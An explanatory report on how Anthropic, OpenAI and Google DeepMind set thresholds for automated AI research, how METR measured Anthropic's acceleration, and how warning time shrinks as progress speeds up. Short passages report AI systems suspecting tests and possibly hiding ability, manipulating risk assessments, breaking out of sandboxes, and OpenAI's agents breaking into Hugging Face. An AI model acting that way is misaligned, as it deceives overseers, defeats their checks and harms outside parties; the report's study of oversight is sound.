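Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Once it has a model beyond the threshold, it must have an outside reviewer examine any report whose public version omits important information. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but the reviewers cannot block a model's development or release.

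The policy also lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to have in place, including ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, and AI that searches those records for suspicious behavior by employees or other AI systems. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should be able to make a strong case that neither a leading government's hackers nor its own chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

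Some of the evidence for such a case may come from the AI itself. Anthropic warns that by then AI could be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and could be able to manipulate it, so the company recommends very high standards of evidence. It already asks Claude for comments, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment.

### The change to Anthropic's pause commitment

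Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were well below the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the duty to pause depend on competitors. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations:

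- It has a model beyond the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then reduce risk at least as much as those competitors.

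If Anthropic and a careless rival reached the threshold together, neither duty would apply, although the danger might be greater than if Anthropic were alone. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

Its reason for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

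thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and writes that the change broke promises on which people had relied. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also means that the old threshold was weaker than it looked. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to rewrite it.

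Anthropic can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Such a pause reduces the risk from outside users but does not by itself prevent a developer from using a model to speed up its own research.

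### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. A model reaches *High* if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

*Critical* means that a model can fully automate AI research and so improve itself recursively. OpenAI recognises this by either of two signs. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that AI lets developers produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

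At High, OpenAI must have security controls that meet its standard for that level. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The gap between the two levels gives OpenAI time to prepare, but nobody can quantify it, because High describes help for researchers while Critical describes either an AI scientist or a pace of progress.

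The Critical definition is hard to apply. OpenAI gives one example of a generational improvement but no method for deciding whether a later improvement is as large. It does not say how many months "several" means or how to test whether an AI agent surpasses research scientists. Two honest evaluators could look at the same year of releases and disagree about whether progress had become three or five times as fast.

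The lagging indicator would also give its warning late. If "several months" means six, a developer working at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the indicator was met. The leading indicator could be met earlier, but only once AI was already better at research than people. OpenAI's lower level makes up for some of this delay, although it requires security controls rather than a halt.

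In 2024, Anthropic stopped setting its tests in advance, saying that precise tests go out of date quickly and could miss new risks or be too cautious. This is a good argument for changing the tests as models improve, but a weaker one for leaving the number of months open or letting the developer alone decide whether it has crossed its own line. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that such policies may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies, according to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026).

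OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without them. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's response at the threshold, like Anthropic's, therefore depends partly on what competitors do.

### Google DeepMind's alert before the next test

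Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert that comes before a *critical capability level*, the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. The company describes the danger from faster AI research as the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

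The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework set two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches one when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the other when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

Below each critical level, the company sets an *alert threshold* on its early-warning tests. A model that crosses it might reach the critical level before the company next runs those tests. The margin needed between the two therefore depends on how often the company tests and how fast its models improve. If scores on a test rose by five points a month and the company tested every three months, the alert threshold would have to be at least 15 points below the critical score. If the pace doubled, the company would have to widen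 the margin to 30 points or test twice as often.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. The plan may include stronger security to keep the model from being stolen and a formal argument that the model is safe to use. The alert does not itself require a pause, and the company says its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

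### People decide at every threshold

All three companies leave the response to these thresholds to people, although a developer could program its computers to stop a training run at a certain test score. Most of the thresholds require some action, but often that action is to assess or report rather than to stop.

| Threshold | Measured quantity | Who decides | Required response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
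| Anthropic, automated research | Replacement of its researchers, or double the rate of overall AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | Duty to review; often only information for a pause |
| OpenAI, High | Help that AI gives its researchers | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Security controls | Duty |
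| OpenAI, Critical | Ability to surpass research scientists, or five times the 2024 pace | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Duty |
| Google DeepMind, alert threshold | Results of early-warning tests | Internal experts and governance bodies | Assessment and response plan | Duty |

Davidson's alerts would also create a duty, and a stronger one than most of these do. A developer without the protective measures would have to stop as soon as it confirmed either sign, whatever its competitors were doing.

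### Drawing the line at human control

Alerts could also be based on signals other than speed. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has begun the Recursive Self Improvement Initiative with a grant of $875,000. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI helps build better AI that can then do the same. The institute observed that nobody had agreed on which signals should trigger closer monitoring. It aims to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify thresholds that people can act on and procedures for escalating the response.

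In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and considers which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration could include whether an AI only writes code that an engineer checks, or also chooses the experiments and starts training its successor without approval. A company can know such facts when it sets up the system, whereas it may need months of data to show that progress has doubled. But the same configuration could be harmless with a weak model and dangerous with a strong one, so an alert based on configuration would still need some test of the model's ability.

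*Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, makes a related argument. It supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but warns that alarm about recursive self-improvement could lead to policies against any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice among researchers. On this view, a doubling of the pace of progress would not justify an alarm if people still directed the work. But Davidson's reasons for a speed-based alert would still apply, because people can approve every step and still move faster than they can build safeguards.

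Anthropic may add a rule to its existing threshold to keep people in control of designing and building new generations of frontier models. UA.News reports that the company is considering this policy change and doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude do that work safely without meaningful human oversight.

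## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A threshold at twice the normal pace of progress works only if someone can measure the pace. A technician can test a reactor's pressure channel by feeding it a known signal and seeing where it trips, but nobody has a known speed-up in AI research to test a measure against. In autumn 2026, estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 12 times, largely because people were measuring different things.

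*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three quantities. The first is the *extent of automation*, the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves. The second is the pace of AI progress, which automation may or may not raise. The third is the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight people achieve. Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors.

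These quantities may not change together. If AI wrote all of a company's code but experiments still had to wait for chips, progress might hardly speed up despite extensive automation. Automation could narrow the oversight gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it if the company kept fewer researchers and they no longer knew the code well enough to notice a mistake.

Anthropic's doubling threshold and Davidson's main alert both depend on how fast AI progresses, but the easiest figures to collect mostly measure how much of the research is automated.

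### Task tests and time horizons

A task test gives a model a piece of research work and scores the result. Developers can run one as soon as a model exists, before it has sped up any research, so Chan and colleagues treat such tests as leading indicators. But most tests cover software engineering, and good models soon score close to the maximum. An early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it also came close to a full score on a long task of which earlier models had solved between half and three quarters. Even a much better successor could score only slightly higher on that task.

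Models may also detect that they are being tested. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model ever hid its research ability during a test, its score would be too low and the alarm would come late.

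Most tests also favour work that a computer can mark. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that developers train models on this kind of work, so scores in coding and mathematics can rise without a matching gain in other abilities that research needs. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace researchers, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, because people can choose the approach and leave the engineering to AI.

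To calculate a model's *time horizon*, METR measures how long each of many tasks takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The original tasks ranged from single steps lasting a second to research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

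A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The uncertainty range for the longer figure extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. Even 80 percent may be too low for a researcher who wants to hand over work without checking it.

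By 2026 these tasks were also too easy for the best models, and METR said in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Analysts have to infer longer horizons from other evidence. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 87 hours by starting from the 12-hour horizon of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and converting the newer model's gain on a capability index into 2.86 doublings. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. This offers some support for the estimate, but three tasks are too few to distinguish an 87-hour horizon from a 50-hour one.

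### Trials, surveys and counts of work

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which tasks people do with AI and which without, then compare the times. This isolates the effect of AI better than the other measures do, but only for the people, tasks and tools in the trial. Chan and colleagues note that a trial takes much more effort than a test or survey. By the time the results are ready, developers may already be using a better model. A trial also measures how fast people finish tasks, and a company whose staff finish tasks twice as fast will not progress twice as fast if experiments limit its progress.

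A company can survey its staff in a day, but people judge their own speed-up badly. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's test results, included heavy users' estimates of their own speed-up. The median was twofold and the mean was above threefold. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, wunan, doubted these figures because an earlier METR trial had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

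METR had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best unreleased model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the whole company had sped up 12-fold, it would have made a year's normal progress every month. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because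 people had put little effort into their answers.

Counts of output don't rely on anyone's opinion, but the output may not be worth much. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this means AI more than doubled each researcher's total output, provided a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

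Suppose every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would write twice as much code. The amount of code could rise eightfold only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of the researcher's time. That is unlikely, so researchers are probably also writing code they would not have bothered with when coding took longer. One reply to Kwa suggests that a team could use the extra code to test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

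Anthropic also grades how much of its research AI leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction, with human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, while AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Other developers have no standard method for producing a comparable figure. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code, but this doesn't measure AI's share of the research.

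The share of research work that AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. Even if AI did its 26 percent instantly, that alone would make research only 1.35 times as fast, though AI also helps people with the other 74 percent.

### Changes of slope on a capability index

A capability index measures progress more directly. It combines results from many tests into one score, so researchers can compare models even after the older tests become too easy. Anthropic uses its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. To estimate a speed-up, analysts plot the scores over time, fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

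Measuring a speed-up takes time, because one unusually good model may be a one-time jump. By Anthropic's earlier estimate, its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year through Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. Suppose this was a single jump, worth about five months of normal progress, and that the old pace then resumed. Progress would appear to be 1.85 times as fast as normal over six months that included the jump, 1.43 times over a year, and 1.21 times over two years. A lasting speed-up of 1.85 times would look the same at six months, so telling the two apart would require scores from later models.

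Anthropic at first described the gain as a one-time jump. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote in its November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 that a change in slope now fit the scores better.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration and find its cause. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews with key employees. thezvi quotes METR's list of evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it model access and usage credits.

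The report, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR had reasons to be less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concern that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

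METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess, again very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal by itself. Most of its contribution came from assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

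Software progress alone probably sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress in a normal year. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, software would have to progress 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. That is well above Davidson's alert threshold of two and close to his danger point of three. The comparison is rough, but a developer following his proposal would at least have had to investigate.

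Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

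Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but it does not rule out showing them to a government in confidence. thezvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

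### Released models and Epoch's index

The acceleration is much harder to see from outside. thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is clearer in three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

Epoch AI's own index, which compares models from many developers, shows no doubling. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. From OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

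Epoch's figures are compatible with METR's, because Anthropic could have doubled its pace while the best models in the industry improved at nearly the old rate, especially if it was catching up or not releasing its strongest models. But Epoch's figures show that the doubling is a finding about one company, and it is based largely on data that only that company and its invited reviewers have seen. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that statement doesn't include a figure for its current speed-up.

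### Anthropic's readings in autumn 2026

Anthropic's estimates rose over the autumn as it included newer models. The table puts them beside METR's.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated speed-up | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | | Not reached |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | No doubling declared |
| Before 5 November | System card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | No doubling declared |
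| 2 November | Share filing | | Possibly near |
| 5 November | METR's report | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Not reached |
| 10 November | Amended share filing | | Reached, based on expected progress |

METR, which had also reviewed a private version of the August risk report, said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News.

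Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* compares the two filings that Anthropic gave to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company warned that it might be approaching its threshold, and on 10 November it treated the threshold as reached.

No measurement crossed two between those dates, but the basis for the decision changed. The passages quoted by thezvi show that the amended filing relied on the company's overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, so the finding of 10 November was a forecast.

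METR's report had come out five days earlier and may have influenced the decision. McCandlish had written that day that the company would soon report where it stood against its policy, so a review was probably already under way.

thezvi argues that Anthropic should have declared the threshold reached on the existing measurements as well. When analysts refitted the data behind the 1.88 estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were two or higher. Roughly speaking, that is a one-in-three chance that the pace had already doubled. Marzocchi and Woo's illustrative threshold for evacuating the area around Vesuvius was a 10 percent chance of eruption. Anthropic's definition gives no probability at which an uncertain doubling counts, so its staff could look at the same estimate and reasonably decide either way.

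He also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep the estimate below two. His reason is that METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. He offers no direct evidence of a motive, and developers have other reasons to change a model before release. Weakening the released version would do little to slow research inside a company that had stronger models.

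In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred", and that this could happen again. The record supports this, since METR dates the change of slope to October 2025, about 13 months before Anthropic said it had reached the threshold. According to thezvi, METR's team had also not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

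A forecast can make up for slow measurement, but only if the forecasters notice the trend in time. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, which supports Anthropic's expectation. But METR was not confident of this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### Measuring the oversight gap

Neither the index nor the share of work that AI leads measures whether people can still supervise the research. Anthropic publishes some relevant figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today. One monitoring system checks every action before an agent carries it out. In more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards.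 It flagged one or two in every thousand, and human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. To tell which, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review how well their oversight worked, including how many defects turned up in AI-generated work. They expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they propose. They also suggest tracking how many high-stakes decisions companies leave to AI, and would worry most if that number and the number of defects rose together.

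Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research during one week in July 2026, and about 12 percent of the portion used for research driven by AI. The company calls these figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. One example is reviewing the cases that the monitors escalate. If the number of agents doubled and the share of escalated cases stayed the same, the reviewers would have about 100 cases to review each week.

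## Warning time when progress speeds itself up

Suppose a developer could measure its pace perfectly and adopted Davidson's thresholds, an alert at a speed-up factor of 2 and a danger point at 3. The margin would always be 1, but the lead time would depend on how quickly the speed-up factor was rising. The example below uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast.

### From a speed-up of two to a speed-up of three

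Call the speed-up factor s. If s doubles every d months, the usual formula for a doubling quantity gives

lead time = d × log₂(3/2) = 0.585d.

If the pace of progress doubles every 12 months, it takes 7.0 months to rise from 2 to 3 times the baseline, compared with 2.3 months if it doubles every 4 months. In the 12-month case, the developer would make as much progress during those 7.0 months as it would in more than 17 months at the baseline pace.

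The doublings may also get shorter. Suppose s rises at a rate proportional to its own square:

ds/dt = k s².

Dividing both sides by s² and integrating gives the time s takes to go from a to b:

time = (1/k) × (1/a − 1/b).

The pace takes 1/(2k) to rise from 1 to 2 and 1/(6k), one third as long, to rise from 2 to 3. If the first doubling took a year, the developer would have four months left at the alert. Someone who assumed the next doubling would also take a year would expect seven months.

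Steady automation is enough to produce this square law. If AI does a share f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then s = 1/(1 − f), which is Amdahl's law. If f rises by a constant amount k each month, s rises by k/(1 − f)² a month, which is k s². Automating the first 50 percent of the work doubles the pace, and automating another 17 percent raises it to three times its original level. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the same law to argue that each further step of automation speeds up research more than the last. A company therefore gives up more progress the later it pauses, so a pause is harder to accept at the alert than it would have been earlier.

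### The delay from averaging

Nobody can measure s at a single moment. A developer measures how much progress it has made over some period and divides by the length of that period. If s doubles every d months, its average over the last W months is

(1/W) ∫ s(u) du, from u = t − W to t,

which works out at

s(t) × [d/(W ln 2)] × (1 − 2^(−W/d)).

If the pace of progress, s(t), doubles every 12 months, an 18-month average is 0.62 times the current pace. The average therefore reaches 2 only when s is about 3.2, five weeks after the developer passed the danger point. A six-month average is 0.85 times the current pace, so it reaches 2 when s is about 2.4, about four months before the danger point. If the developer measures only every two months, as Davidson proposes, it could lose up to two of those four months.

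| How s grows | Time from 2 to 3 | When a 6-month average reads 2 | When an 18-month average reads 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 7.0 months | 4.1 months left | 1.2 months too late |
| Square law, 12 months from 1 to 2 | 4.0 months | 1.2 months left | 2.8 months too late |
| Doubles every 4 months, starting from 1 | 2.3 months | 0.4 months too late | 3.9 months too late |

A shorter window causes more false alarms. Suppose each measurement of total progress is typically off by one month's normal progress. An average uses two measurements, one at each end of the window, and their combined error is about 1.4 months. This makes the estimate of s uncertain by 0.24 over a six-month window, but by only 0.08 over 18 months. If the true pace were steady at 1.6, the six-month average would be 2 or more about one time in 22, and the 18-month average almost never would.

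The developer could keep the long window and act on a lower reading, much as reactor engineers lower a setpoint to allow for instrument error. If the pace doubles every 12 months, the 18-month average is 1.24 when the current pace is 2. But a few good ideas from human researchers could also produce a reading of 1.24, and 1.24 would be the wrong threshold if the pace were doubling at some other rate.

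METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times is also an average over about a year. The pace could have doubled during that year, ending at about 2.6 times, or jumped to 1.9 times at the start and stayed there. The published range of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough to be consistent with both.

### Time to evaluate, add safeguards and legislate

METR's study took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and METR published the report a week later. In the 12-month case, a developer relying on a six-month average would have just under six weeks left when such a report came out, and would not yet have changed anything. The study was not unusually slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, more than two months after the report's date.

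Official assessments can take longer. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. By October its leaders had decided they could not wait a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cited a study of the software tasks that the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate. The length of those tasks had grown from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August.

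Safeguards take time to install even when a company has already stopped some of its work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its model training while it added security and monitoring. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), by late September OpenAI had found more troubling behaviour by its agents and again paused training of its most advanced models. The company was still finding gaps more than two months after the break-in. The safeguards it was adding were for AI progressing at its current pace, and the ones Davidson lists for a developer at the alert level are more demanding.

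Legislation is slower still. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the means to pace automated AI research. IFP, a policy institute in Washington, responded with 23 recommendations, including that Congress require companies to be open about how they manage the risks. In early December, Anthropic's chief executive was still setting out what a law should contain, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Even changing the rules of an existing institution takes time. The US president gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to overhaul its rules, and the latest changes to the International Health Regulations took over a year to come into force after countries agreed on them. If s doubled every 12 months, it would rise from 2 to 5.7 in 18 months.

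In the slower cases, the time between the alert and the danger point could be just long enough for an outside evaluation, but it would be too short to pass a new law. IFP raises this problem by asking how long policymakers would have if progress stayed exponential. One option is to pass the law beforehand and have it take effect at the threshold. Another is to slow the feedback loop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a proposal to require developers to wait before using a new model for AI research.

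### Signs of a stronger feedback loop

All these lead times assume that s keeps rising after it reaches 2. Researchers disagree about whether it would. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others warn in a joint paper that years of AI progress could happen in months or less. They also accept that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this.

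AI's contribution to research is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. But the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Under Amdahl's law, as AI speeds up the work it does well, the work it does badly soon determines the overall pace.

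AI might also get better at choosing experiments, a skill that researchers call *taste*. Some models of the loop count only the research work that AI does itself. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI's taste against that of human experts, also counts the extra progress a company gets from each experiment on the same chips when taste improves. In the paper's model, progress in algorithms would sustain itself under a wide range of assumptions if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. The result depends on this full automation, and the paper describes its calculations as naive extrapolations.

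Revenue provides a slower feedback loop, because better models bring in money for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had long been growing faster than OpenAI, so the combined growth rate can rise even if neither company's growth speeds up.

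### The September 2026 estimate

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. By *self-sustaining acceleration* they mean that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

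The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capability index, which is 6.5 points per unit on a logarithmic scale. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that level, a 1 percent gain in efficiency improves AI's research ability just enough to produce another 1 percent gain.

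To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a more recent model. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, well below 15 percent. A 1 percent gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of only about 0.56 percent, and each later round would add less. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still.

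They also think the return has been rising. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year of models, so the current return could be higher, just as the current s can differ from its average. If the return had risen in a straight line from zero, it would now be about 17 percent, above the threshold. If the true productivity gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives about 9 percent. The threshold could also be higher than they estimate. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it were growing ninefold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the return to research would halve and the threshold would double to about 31 percent.

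A loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still triple the pace. Suppose people and chips keep adding research effort at the old rate, and each gain returns a fraction G of itself. The pace then settles at

1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G)

times its old value. With G at 0.56, that is 2.3, above the alert. It reaches the danger point of 3 when G is two thirds, which corresponds to about 10 percent per index point instead of 15. This simple sum ignores growth in the computing power used for training, which would raise the result, and any shortage that weakened the loop, which would lower it. So the finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining offers little reassurance to someone worried about a threefold speed-up.

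*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a similar boundary using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. The number is the extra research productivity that each improvement brings, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. Near 1, they grow so slowly that AI self-improvement can cross the boundary before anyone measures an acceleration. Progress can also be fast with the number still below 1, because of added staff and chips. Improvements that pass between companies count too. If two companies each had a number of 0.7 from their own work and gained another 0.4 from the other's, their combined number would be 1.1, although neither would be above 1 alone.

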